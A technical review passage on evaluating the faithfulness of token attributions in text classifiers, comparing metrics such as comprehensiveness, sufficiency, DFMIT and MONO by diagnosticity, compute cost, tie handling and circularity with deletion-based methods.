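### Ties and the low score of DFMIT

DFMIT's 8.1% success rate is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because the estimate counts ties as failures. DFMIT scores u above the random attribution v only when removing u's top word changes the predicted class and removing v's top word does not. If both removals change the class, or neither does, the two attributions tie. Ties are common because removing one word rarely changes the class, so the other 91.9% of pairs are not all cases in which v scored higher.

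The ranking does not depend on this rule. If a tie counted as half a success, the average result of breaking ties at random, DFMIT's diagnosticity would be at most 54.0% on BERT and 55.2% on the CNN, and it would reach those values only if it never preferred the random scores. The diagnosticity of the other metrics could not fall, so DFMIT would still be last. But it would be uninformative, whereas under the current rule it seems to be almost always wrong.

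DFFOT also ties when no removal changes the class. This may partly explain its weak result with the CNN on AG News, although the study does not report how often such ties occurred. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, CORR and MONO use probabilities, so exact ties should be much rarer.

### Counting forward passes

Chan and colleagues measure cost in forward passes because running the model takes nearly all the time needed to compute these metrics. The table shows the number of passes needed to evaluate one attribution of a text with n tokens, followed by the averages they recorded.

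| Metric | Passes for n tokens | SST | IMDB | AG News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMIT | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 5, or n if smaller | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 5, or n if smaller | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DFFOT | between 1 and n | 9.3 | 78.7 | 30.0 | 39.4 |
| CORR | n | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 | 87.1 |
| MONO | n | 20.3 | 193.1 | 47.7 | 87.1 |

The figure of 5 counts one pass for each of the five cut-offs and leaves out the pass on the complete text, whose result is usually already available. The differences hardly matter for short sentences, since MONO needs only about four times as many passes as comprehensiveness on SST. But evaluating one attribution method on all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take 125,000 passes with comprehensiveness and about 4.8 million with MONO.

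DFFOT removes words until the class changes, so an attribution that ranks words poorly usually takes more passes to evaluate than one that ranks them well. These passes must run one at a time, because each result determines whether another is needed, while the other metrics can process all of their shortened texts at once. On hardware that handles many inputs in parallel, DFFOT could therefore take longer than a metric that needs more passes.

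Two metrics that use the same number of passes can require different amounts of computation, because a model can process a short text faster than a long one. Over the five cut-offs, sufficiency keeps an average of 17.2% of the tokens, while comprehensiveness keeps 82.8%. Sufficiency should therefore require less computation, unless the software pads all inputs to the same length. Similarly, MONO's inputs contain about half of the text on average, while CORR's are each missing only one token. For occlusion scores, CORR could require almost no additional computation, because computing the scores already required the same n passes.

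### Diagnosticity first, then cost

Chan and colleagues recommend considering a metric's diagnosticity before the amount of computation it needs. They rule out any metric whose diagnosticity is below an acceptable level, because a metric that cannot separate faithful attributions from random ones is useless even if it is fast. Among the remaining metrics, someone short of time or hardware may choose a faster one with lower diagnosticity. Chan and colleagues do not say what the acceptable level should be, except that a diagnosticity below 0.1 is too low.

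By this rule, the study recommends always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DFFOT has lower diagnosticity and requires more computation. DFMIT is the fastest metric, but the study rejects it because its diagnosticity is below 0.1. That is true of the average over both models (9.3%) but not of the CNN alone (10.5%). The study also rejects CORR and MONO because they require much more computation for what it calls a similar level of diagnosticity.

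That description fits MONO better than CORR, which scores almost ten points below comprehensiveness on BERT. The decision to use MONO depends only on how much computation it requires. A researcher with a few hundred short sentences to evaluate could use it without losing any measurable diagnosticity, and would also test the lower half of the ranking.

The rule does not justify using both recommended metrics. Comprehensiveness has higher average diagnosticity than sufficiency on both models and needs the same number of passes, so ranking by diagnosticity and then by cost would select comprehensiveness alone. The better reason to report sufficiency as well is that it measures something different.

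Comprehensiveness's diagnosticity of 76.7% on BERT means that it failed to rate a real attribution above random numbers in nearly a quarter of the pairs, so anyone using it to check single attributions would make many mistakes. It is much more reliable for comparing methods over many texts. If the errors on different texts were independent, a majority vote over 11 texts would favour the real method over random scores about 98% of the time. Two real attribution methods are presumably harder to tell apart, so comparing them would take more texts.

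### Later studies that use diagnosticity

Other researchers have since measured diagnosticity, sometimes with very different results. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) measured it for comprehensiveness and sufficiency as baselines for their own softer metrics, which blank out parts of each token's embedding. They used BERT and two related models on SST, AG News and two datasets with longer texts, and tested every combination of text and attribution method instead of a sample. Comprehensiveness again had the higher average diagnosticity, at 39.4% compared with 34.9% for sufficiency. On SST, comprehensiveness scored 40.9%, far below the 75.4% in the earlier study of BERT.

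The choice of attribution methods cannot account for the whole gap. Zhao and Aletras did not include LIME or occlusion, which remove words as the metrics do. But even if comprehensiveness was higher for those two methods than for random scores in every pair in the earlier study, it must still have been higher for the gradient-based scores in about 65% of the BERT pairs. In Zhao and Aletras's later study, it was higher for integrated gradients than for random scores only 42.8% of the time.

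A more likely cause is a change to the metrics. Zhao and Aletras count any removal that raises the probability as a drop of zero, which can turn a difference between two attributions into a tie. They then divide by the drop that a blank input causes. This doesn't change which attribution scores higher if that drop is positive, but the result is undefined if the blank input has at least as high a probability as the full text. They do not report how many pairs were tied or undefined, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. A diagnosticity figure applies to a particular implementation of a metric, tested with particular methods and texts, and may not hold for other versions with the same name.

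Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extended diagnosticity to language models' natural-language explanations. Random text would be a poor substitute for an unfaithful explanation, so they edited the facts stored in a model. For example, one version of a model is edited to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one version should be unfaithful to the other.

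Unlike the original golden set, this design allows a rough check on the labels. In an early version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities that each edited model assigned to the two explanations, assuming that the faithful one should be more probable. The faithful explanation nearly always had the higher probability in the fact-checking task, but it did so less than half of the time in a task about analogies between capital cities, so ε was probably not small in the analogy task.

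Ties matter in this work too. The Filler Tokens metric replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes. In the paper's early version, its diagnosticity on fact-checking with the Qwen 2.5 model was 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it measured the change in probability. According to the published abstract, continuous metrics are generally more diagnostic than yes-or-no ones, though they can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model. Much of that advantage probably comes from counting ties as failures, as with DFMIT.

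No one seems to have repeated the full comparison of six metrics on language models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *ICE*, in which Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. For 500 texts per dataset, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and measured how much of the original prediction remained, then repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. An attribution's win rate is the share of random selections it beats. The repeated draws mean the test takes about 50 times as much computation as calculating the metric once.

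The win rate averaged over texts is calculated in the same way as the diagnosticity of a sufficiency-like metric on a golden set with only one attribution method. With deletion as the removal operator, the win rates for attention weights on short film-review sentences ranged from 45.4% to 68.4% across the seven models. For gradients, they ranged from 40.5% to 56.0%, with five of the seven models below 50%. The results varied more on IMDB reviews, from 42.6% to 91.4% for gradients.

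These values are mostly lower than the 71.0% and 79.3% that sufficiency achieved on BERT for SST and IMDB, but the studies differ in models, attribution methods and cut-offs. Chan and colleagues assume that the real attribution is more faithful than the random one, so they count a low percentage against the metric. Basu and Chakraborty instead trust the metric, so they take a win rate below 50% to mean that the attribution is "anti-faithful", or worse than picking tokens at random.

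## What a comparison with random scores can show

Chan and colleagues measured diagnosticity to find out which metrics researchers should use, and one of the two uses they have in mind is comparing attribution methods. Yet every pair in their golden sets matches a method with random scores, never with another method. Getting from these pairs to a recommendation takes four assumptions:

1. On nearly every text, the method's attribution is more faithful than the random one.
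2. A metric that separates methods from random scores also separates better methods from worse ones.
3. The methods in the pairs do not work in the same way as the metrics.
4. A tie between two attributions is as bad as a wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues give a reason for the assumption about single texts, build the one about ties into their formula, and leave the other two unstated.

### Real attributions and random scores on a single text

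A real attribution method should beat random scores on average, but the golden set requires the real attribution to be very likely the better one in every pair. That depends on how well the method did on each text, which nobody knows.

Suppose a prediction depends on one word out of 20, and the attribution that ranks this word higher is more faithful. If the method ranks the word first, random scores can't rank it higher. If the method ranks it fifth, random scores rank it higher 20% of the time, and if the method ranks it tenth, 45% of the time. A method can therefore be clearly more faithful than random scores on average and still be less faithful on many texts.

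One of the six attribution variants might not be better than random scores, even on average. It scores each token by the mean of the saliency gradient's derivatives. As Chan and colleagues define it, this measures how fast the output changes when every number in the token's embedding increases by the same small amount. Deleting or replacing a word does not change the embedding in this way. If these scores were no better than random, about half of the pairs containing them would have the wrong label. The variant supplies a sixth of the golden set, so about 8% of all labels would be wrong.

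An error rate of that size would probably not reorder the metrics, so this is the least worrying of the four assumptions.

### From random scores to real competitors

A metric could recompute all six variants for a text and check whether the attribution under test matches one of them. It would return 1 plus a random number between 0 and 1 for a match, and 0 otherwise. This would be easy to program with a fixed seed for LIME's random sampling. The metric would score the real attribution higher in every pair of the golden set, so its diagnosticity would be 100%, far above that of comprehensiveness. But it would do no better than chance at choosing between LIME and integrated gradients, and it would give 0 to a perfect attribution from any method not on its list.

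The theorem about ε doesn't apply here, because it covers wrong labels and not a change in the kind of pair. If a fraction m of the pairs a researcher cares about are pairs of two methods, the imagined metric's success rate is 1 − m/2. For someone who only compares methods, m is 1 and the rate is 50%.

Real metrics are less extreme than this, but they can give consistent results for random scores and conflicting results for attribution methods. Zhou and Shah applied six metrics to five attribution methods and a random baseline. They used film-review sentences from SST and a classifier built on RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. Their versions of the two correlation metrics use ranks.

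| Metric | Better | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.682 | 0.612 | 0.525 | 0.509 | 0.327 | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.108 | 0.212 |
| DFMIT | higher | 25.5% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| DFFOT | lower | 28.1% | 36.1% | 39.6% | 40.6% | 54.5% | 72.3% |
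| Deletion rank correlation | higher | 0.527 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.004 |
| Insertion rank correlation | higher | 0.342 | 0.458 | 0.468 | 0.396 | 0.521 | 0.599 |

Leaving aside insertion rank correlation, every metric ranks random scores last and gradients just above them. But occlusion ranks first of the five methods on two metrics, third on sufficiency and fourth on the other two. LIME ranks much more consistently, first or second on all five, so the metrics do agree to some extent about the methods. Still, knowing that a metric ranks random scores last would not have been enough to predict where it ranks occlusion.

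Chan and colleagues write in their introduction that a metric is diagnostic "only if" it can clearly distinguish random attributions from real ones. Read literally, this is a sensible minimum requirement, since a metric that fails it has something badly wrong with it. But their recommendation also ranks metrics by their percentages, so that a metric with 77% is considered better than one with 67%. The test doesn't support this ranking unless metrics that are better at rejecting random attributions are also better at comparing methods.

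### Methods that work like the metrics

Occlusion and LIME, which together supply a third of the golden set, remove words just as the metrics do.

The overlap can determine in advance how occlusion compares with random scores. On SST and IMDB, which have only two classes, no random attribution can beat occlusion on DFMIT if the method and the metric remove words in the same way. The problem is milder for comprehensiveness. An SST sentence has about 20 tokens, so the 1% and 5% cut-offs each remove one token if the software rounds up, and no attribution can outscore occlusion at those two of the five cut-offs.

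The labels of these pairs may still be right, since occlusion is presumably more faithful than random numbers. But the metric would have produced the same result even if it could not detect faithfulness in an attribution from another procedure. The overlap also helps some metrics more than others. CORR repeats occlusion's calculation, while sufficiency keeps only a few words, which occlusion never does.

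Separate figures for each attribution method would show how much this matters, but Chan and colleagues report only pooled ones. A metric that succeeded in 95% of the pairs with LIME or occlusion and 60% of those with gradient-based scores would have a pooled diagnosticity of about 72%. A metric that reached 72% with every method would have the same pooled figure but would be more useful for judging a new attribution method.

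### What a tie should count for

Counting ties as failures is what gives DFMIT its dismal diagnosticity, and Zhou and Shah's results make it possible to estimate by how much. Removing LIME's top word changed the predicted class in 25.5% of their sentences, and removing a random word did so in 3.4%. If the two events are independent, there are three possible outcomes:

- DFMIT scores LIME higher in 0.255 × 0.966, or about 25%, of pairs.
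- It scores the random attribution higher in 0.034 × 0.745, or about 2.5%.
- The two tie in the remaining 73%, nearly always because neither removal changes the class.

On the same data, DFMIT's diagnosticity depends on how ties are counted. It is 25% if ties count as failures and 61% if each tie gets half credit. If ties are excluded, DFMIT is right in about 91% of the remaining pairs, assuming LIME is the more faithful in every pair.

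Independence is a doubtful assumption, because removing any word can easily change the predicted class of a sentence near the boundary between classes. But the assumption has little effect on the results. However much the two events overlap, DFMIT scores LIME higher in 22% to 25.5% of all pairs and in at least 88% of pairs that are not tied. The half-credit figure does not change, because for a yes-or-no metric it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates.

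Zhou and Shah's rates average 17.8% when weighted by the mix of methods in the golden set, and the same arithmetic then predicts a diagnosticity of about 17.2%. This is close to what Chan and colleagues measured, which was 14.8% on SST with BERT and 17.3% with the CNN. The models differ, so some of the agreement may be chance, but ties seem to explain nearly all of DFMIT's low score.

How ties should be counted depends on what the metric is used for. A metric that ties three times out of four doesn't help someone flag individual unfaithful attributions, so a tie is a failure for that purpose. Ties are acceptable when comparing methods over a dataset. On 100 texts, the 22-point gap between LIME's rate and the random one would have a standard error of about 5 points, so even DFMIT would separate them. Ignoring ties altogether would still be a mistake, because a metric that gave one correct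 answer in a thousand pairs and tied on the rest would score 100%.

Zaman and Srivastava's paper on language models' written explanations compares yes-or-no and continuous forms of four metrics that alter a model's written reasoning and look for a change in its answer. The early version of the paper counted ties as failures, but the published version gives them half credit, so a metric returning random values would score 0.5. With the Qwen 2.5 model, the average score over the four metrics and four tasks rose from 0.08 to 0.50 for the yes-or-no forms and from 0.55 to 0.58 for the continuous forms. The average advantage of the continuous forms therefore shrank from 0.48 to 0.08. They still score higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so some of the advantage is real, but most of the original gap came from the scoring rule.

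### The conflict over monotonicity

MONO did well in Chan and colleagues' study, but on a closely related metric, Zhou and Shah's insertion rank correlation, random scores did best, at 0.599 against 0.342 for LIME. This metric ranks the six attributions in nearly the reverse of their order by comprehensiveness.

Zhou and Shah trace this to words that count against the prediction. These words get negative scores, so they rank below words that have no effect. The metric starts from an empty text and adds words from the bottom of the ranking up. With an accurate attribution, the probability falls as the opposing words are added, then rises as the supporting words are added. This produces a U-shaped curve, which is deeper for better attributions. Random scores mix the two kinds of word, so on average the probability climbs more or less steadily from its value for the empty text to its value for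 the full one, which is the pattern the metric scores highly.

Zhou and Shah see no obvious way to fix the metric. The toolkit paper that Chan and colleagues cite for MONO left out all words with negative scores, but an attribution method could exploit that by lowering every score until only the top word's is still non-negative. The method would then get a perfect correlation as long as removing that word lowered the probability. Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores barely changed the results. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is not a good measure of an explanation's quality, and they list Chan and colleagues' study among those that used it.

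The two formulas differ, however. With ρₛ for the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, insertion rank correlation is

INS = ρₛ( [0, 1, …, n], [p(x ∖ top(n)), p(x ∖ top(n−1)), …, p(x)] )

MONO uses the same probabilities but leaves out the one for the empty text. INS compares the order of the probabilities with the order in which the words are added, while MONO compares the probabilities themselves with the attribution scores.

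A small example shows how much these details can matter. An invented classifier starts with a 0.5 probability of "positive", adds 0.4 for "wonderful" and subtracts 0.1 each for "slow" and "long", so it gives "long slow wonderful film" a probability of 0.7. Because the words act separately, there is little doubt about the correct attribution: 0.4 for "wonderful", 0 for "film" and −0.1 for each of the other two. Adding the words from lowest to highest attribution produces the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, which is the U shape that Zhou and Shah describe. The table changes INS into MONO one step at a time. Its results for random attributions are averages over every possible ranking of the words, with evenly spaced scores.

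| Calculation | Correct attribution | Random attributions, average |
|---|---|---|
| INS | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| INS without the empty text | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Pearson correlation with evenly spaced scores | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| MONO, with the actual scores | 0.92 | 0.22 |

On INS, no order of the four words scores worse than the correct one, but on MONO, the correct attribution beats every random order. Most of the change in the correct attribution's value comes from using the sizes of the scores instead of their ranks. Both opposing words have scores close to that of the neutral word, so their low positions hardly affect MONO, while the high score of "wonderful" matches the high probability of the full text. Lopsided scores alone do not produce a high MONO, since assigning the same four scores to the words at random gives an average of only about 0.2.

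So both findings could be correct. The example doesn't prove this, because the empty text is one point out of five here but one out of about twenty in an SST sentence, and because stronger opposing words would hurt MONO too. The studies also used different models, and Zhou and Shah compared averages while Chan and colleagues counted wins. A direct test would be to replace the scores in the golden set with their ranks and recalculate MONO. If its diagnosticity fell sharply, its success would have depended on the sizes of the scores, and researchers would have no reason to trust it with a method that produces only a ranking.

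### Pairs built by editing a model

Zaman and Srivastava's Causal Diagnosticity framework makes the test harder by replacing random numbers with an explanation that fits a differently edited copy of the model. In the counting task, for example, the model has to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two, and it is still two for a copy edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture. The faithful explanation and the alternative are both fluent and differ in little beyond the edited facts, so a metric can't succeed just by rejecting nonsense.

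The main experiments use Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The main technique, in-context editing, adds the new fact to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations to fit the edits instead of having the models generate them, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact.

Several metrics alter the explanation and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. Filler Tokens replaces the explanation with dots, Early Answering cuts it short, and Adding Mistakes changes a word to its opposite. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, and a fall is treated as evidence against faithfulness. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. The table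 gives each metric's diagnosticity, where 0.5 is chance level. CC-SHAP's figures are for explanations written before the answer.

| Metric | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Multi-step: Qwen | Multi-step: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
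| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.512 |

The table leaves out the analogy task, whose results Zaman and Srivastava call unreliable because the edits often failed. Filler Tokens is the only metric significantly above chance for both models on every task. Most of the other metrics score close to 0.5, which suggests that telling apart two sensible explanations is much harder than rejecting random ones. The comparison with token attributions is loose because the metrics and models differ.

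Filler Tokens' lead is also fragile. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights directly, with a technique called MEMIT, the metric's diagnosticity on the counting task fell from 0.630 to 0.496, although the edits were more successful on that task. On fact-checking it fell from 0.828 to 0.498, but the edits for that task mostly failed, so the labels were poor. With explanations that Qwen wrote itself, Filler Tokens was near chance on all four tasks, and Paraphrasing had the best overall record. This result is also hard to interpret, because those explanations often did not reflect the edits.

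Even when the edits succeed, a metric could score well on this test without measuring faithfulness. On fact-checking, the faithful explanation was nearly always the more probable one, so a metric that simply favoured the more probable explanation would have a diagnosticity close to 1.0, higher than any metric in the table. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation repeats a fact already in the prompt, so its high probability is unsurprising and is little evidence of how the model reached its answer. The two explanations are more alike than a real attribution and random numbers are, but they still differ in probability as well as faithfulness.

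The design also doesn't apply directly to token attributions. Two copies of a model that give different answers about Rihanna's profession may rely equally on the words "Rihanna" and "singer" in the question, so the same token scores could be faithful to both. To adapt the design, researchers need models that rely on different words, which they can create by planting artificial cues in the training data.

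## Using deletion to judge deletion

On some deletion metrics, no method can score better than occlusion, because occlusion performs the same calculation as the metric. Ju and colleagues see this overlap as a problem for deletion metrics in general. They argue that a deletion metric is itself an attribution method, so using it to grade another method measures only how similar the two are.

### The circularity argument

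This version of AOPC removes the top k% of a text's words and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The fall is a score for the group of words, much as an attribution is a score for one word. If the group is a single word and the removal operator is deletion, the fall equals the word's occlusion, or leave-one-out, score. A method will therefore do well on this metric to the extent that it agrees with occlusion, but the calculation does not establish that occlusion is right.

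An attribution method and a metric can agree and both be wrong. Ju and colleagues adapt an attack by Slack and colleagues so that it targets occlusion. The attacker builds a classifier that handles complete sentences normally but passes any sentence with a missing word to a second, unrelated model. Occlusion then describes the second model. A metric that deletes one word at a time also queries the second model, so it gives occlusion a perfect score, even though no prediction on a complete sentence depends on that model. Such a classifier is contrived, and anyone who knew its structure would see the problem.

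Comprehensiveness is exactly equivalent to occlusion only when it removes one word, because occlusion never removes several words together. In the earlier example of "great superb slow film", occlusion gives "superb" and "film" the same score, so it may well rank "film" higher and get a comprehensiveness of 0 instead of 0.2. Zhou and Shah's results on SST show the same weakness, with occlusion doing worse on comprehensiveness than even integrated gradients, which deletes nothing.

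An attribution method that uses the same removal operator as the metric therefore won't necessarily score best when the metric removes many words. The objection still has some merit, because the choice of operator may favour one method over another.

### Three removal operators, three winners

Ju and colleagues tested this with a BERT classifier on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The classifier's accuracy was 86.4%. They compared three attribution methods that remove words in different ways:

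- Occlusion deletes the word.
- Marg replaces the word with alternatives that BERT considers likely in that position, and averages the classifier's output over them.
- HEDGE repeatedly splits the sentence where the words on either side interact least. It scores each span by replacing all the other words with padding and measuring how far the prediction is from the boundary between the classes.

Each metric alters 20% of the words. Besides AOPC, the study uses the area under the curve (AUC) of the probability as the metric alters the words one by one. When a metric alters the top-ranked words, a low AUC is good.

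| Metric | Better | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deleting top words | higher | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| AUC, deleting top words | lower | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AOPC, replacing top words | higher | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| AUC, replacing top words | lower | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| AOPC, padding unimportant words | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
| AUC, padding unimportant words | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

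The choice between AOPC and AUC never changes which method scores better, but the choice of operator does. Occlusion scores better when the metric deletes words, and Marg scores better when the metric replaces them with words sampled from BERT, the same source Marg uses for its alternatives. With deletion, no method can beat occlusion on AOPC for sentences of fewer than ten words. The study rounds 20% down, so it removes just one word from these sentences, and occlusion's first choice is the word whose deletion has the largest effect.

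Marg's win is less certain because its lead over occlusion on AOPC is only 0.013 and the study gives no margins of error. Marg's lead on AUC is larger.

HEDGE's win is the hardest to interpret because the padding metrics use a new operator and also apply it to different words, the ones that the attribution ranks as unimportant. The AOPC values in that row must be the probability that remains rather than the fall, since an average fall of 0.978 is hardly possible and would be a bad result after removing unimportant words. The test therefore resembles sufficiency. Ju and colleagues say they designed it to favor HEDGE, and it matches HEDGE's procedure of padding everything outside a span. Padding the top-ranked words would have isolated the effect of the operator, but they report no such result. HEDGE came last on the other four metrics, including AOPC with deletion, which its own developers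 had used.

A proof about linear models shows the dependence on the operator more clearly than the experiment does. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) study image classifiers, where the operator is the "baseline" that replaces each pixel. For a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, they prove that occlusion and integrated gradients are optimal on the deletion metric if the baseline is zero. If the baseline adds random noise to the pixel, the optimal methods are the saliency gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

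The two baselines disagree because setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, whereas adding noise between 0 and 1 changes it by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. Suppose that two features have weights 1 and 3 and values 6 and 1. The first matters more if they are set to zero (6 against 3), and the second matters more if they receive noise (0.5 against 1.5). The baselines measure different properties of the same model, and their disagreement cannot come from hidden reasoning because the workings of a linear model are fully known. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on a large image classifier, and the ranking by the deletion metric depended heavily on the baseline.

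### Attributions that solve a metric

Zhou and Shah cite Ju and colleagues' observation that some metrics favour some methods, and take it to its extreme. If a metric measures the quality of an attribution, why not search directly for the attribution with the best value? For a text x of L words and a metric m on which higher is better, they say that an attribution e* solves m if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every e ∈ ℝᴸ

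Their first theorem is that occlusion solves DFMIT and deletion rank correlation, the rank-based version of CORR. For DFMIT, however, this is certain only with two classes.

Anyone who trusted either metric would have no reason to use a method other than occlusion. Zhou and Shah accept that the metrics may be at fault instead, because DFMIT cannot cope with redundant words. They therefore move to the two most popular metrics, comprehensiveness (κ) and sufficiency (σ), and combine them into one target:

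Δ(x, e) = κ(x, e) − σ(x, e)

The probability of the full text appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

Δ(x, e) = 1/(L + 1) × Σ_{l=0}^{L} [ p(top(l)) − p(x ∖ top(l)) ]

Each term of Δ is the classifier's probability given only the top l words minus its probability given only the other words. Reversing a ranking changes the sign of Δ, so the average Δ over random rankings should be zero. The first and last terms cancel, so Δ cannot exceed 0.9 for a sentence of 19 words, the average length in the study.

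Two properties make the search practical. Δ depends only on the ranking, so the number of candidates is finite, although 19 words have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders. It is also a sum in which each term depends only on the words ranked so far, so an unfinished ranking already has a partial score. Beam search uses these partial scores to keep the B most promising rankings at each stage:

1. Start with an empty ranking.
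2. Extend each ranking in the beam with every word it does not yet contain.
3. Add the new term of Δ to each extended ranking's total.
4. Keep the B rankings with the highest totals and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rankings are complete, and choose the best one.
6. Score the words L, L − 1, and so on down to 1, then subtract the same number from every score so that as many as possible have the same sign as their occlusion scores.

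The sixth step is needed because some words count against the prediction and should have negative scores.

With a beam of one, the search on "great superb slow film" is short enough to do by hand. The probability is 0.9 with only "great" and 0.8 with only the other three words, so the first term for "great" is 0.1.

| Position | Term of Δ for each candidate | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First | great 0.1, superb 0.1, film −0.3, slow −0.5 | great |
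| Second | superb 0.5, film 0.1, slow −0.1 | superb |
| Third | film 0.5, slow 0.3 | film |

"Slow" comes last, and Δ is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.22. This is ranking A, the one that fits the classifier. Unlike occlusion, the search distinguishes "superb" from "film", because it tests the removal of "superb" after "great" has been removed. A wider beam helps when the best word at one stage leads to a worse ranking overall, but it does not guarantee the best possible Δ.

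### Results and checks for overfitting

On SST with a RoBERTa classifier, beam search with a beam size of 100 gave an average Δ of 0.720. LIME came second at 0.649, followed by SHAP (0.578), integrated gradients (0.481), occlusion (0.469) and gradients (0.218). Random scores averaged 0.006.

A search for high values of Δ should find them, but this one was also fast. With a beam of one, it reached a Δ of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per sentence. The full beam of 100 took 4.37 seconds, and LIME took 4.75. Zhou and Shah conclude that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure quality, there is no reason not to use the search.

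Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had earlier found something similar in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They searched for a separate set of words at each cut-off instead of a single ranking, and gave every method the same computing budget. Of the methods they tested on six text datasets, which included LIME and integrated gradients, only their own search algorithm consistently beat random search. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness.

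Optimizing for a metric can make it a worse measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways. On DFFOT, which was not part of the target, the search had the best result, changing the class after removing 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. It did less well on the metrics that remove one word at a time. It scored 25.0% on DFMIT, slightly behind LIME's 25.5% and occlusion's 26.4%, and its deletion rank correlation was 0.438, compared with 0.527 for LIME. The gains therefore carried over to a metric that, like comprehensiveness, removes top-ranked words cumulatively, but not to the metrics that remove words individually.

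The search might also rank a word highly because removing it happens to have an unusual effect on one particular fragment of the sentence. To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, so that the metrics removed the words in other combinations. With noise of standard deviation 4, neighbouring words change places about 43% of the time, and words ten places apart about 4%. The search's results worsened slightly faster than the other methods' on comprehensiveness and DFFOT but remained the best. Its scores also matched human ratings of the words' sentiment better than any other method's except LIME's, and it did about as well as existing methods at finding planted cues. Agreement with human ratings is weak evidence of faithfulness, but a search that exploited quirks of the model would probably have picked stranger words.

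Zhou and Shah say that these findings "largely dispel every concern", which is too strong. Apart from the comparisons with human ratings and planted cues, every check uses a metric that deletes words, and so does the search. They chose deletion because it is popular and treat the best operator as a separate question, but changing the operator changed which method scored best in Ju and colleagues' experiment. They did not search with deletion and then evaluate with replacement or padding. If the search still scored best in that test, its ranking would have captured something about the model beyond its response to deleted words.

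### The premise that separates the two papers

Zhou and Shah describe a "definition-evaluation duality": any metric defines an attribution method, namely the one that solves it, and any method defines a metric. To turn a method d into a metric, measure how far an attribution is from d's:

m(x, e) = −‖ e − d(x) ‖

Method d always ranks first on this metric. Hardly anyone would accept distance from LIME as a measure of faithfulness, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that it looks like circular logic. Ju and colleagues object that single-word deletion is the same sort of metric, with occlusion in place of LIME.

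The two papers agree that metrics and methods are interchangeable, but they disagree about whether a deletion metric should be the target. Zhou and Shah's recommendation depends on accepting comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality, which they justify by arguing that a metric's quality "can be loosely inferred from its adoption by the community". Ju and colleagues regard that adoption as part of the problem, because new papers have to report the same metrics as old ones for their results to be comparable. Ju and colleagues have the stronger argument here, since a metric can become standard because earlier papers used it, whether or not it measures faithfulness.

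But their conclusion that researchers should stop using these metrics for comparisons goes further than their experiment. The experiment shows that there may be no single ranking that holds for every operator, but not that the ranking for a particular operator is meaningless. Deleting the words that occlusion ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.541 on average, which is a fact about the classifier. Someone who wants to know which words would change the prediction if deleted can reasonably prefer the method that finds them, and should then use the search.

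The disagreement is therefore about what a token attribution should describe. If it should describe the effects of deleting words, the metric is its definition, and optimizing the metric is not circular. If it should describe how the model processed the complete text, deletion is only indirect evidence, and a better search cannot make that evidence more relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which refers to the model's reasoning, fits the second reading better.

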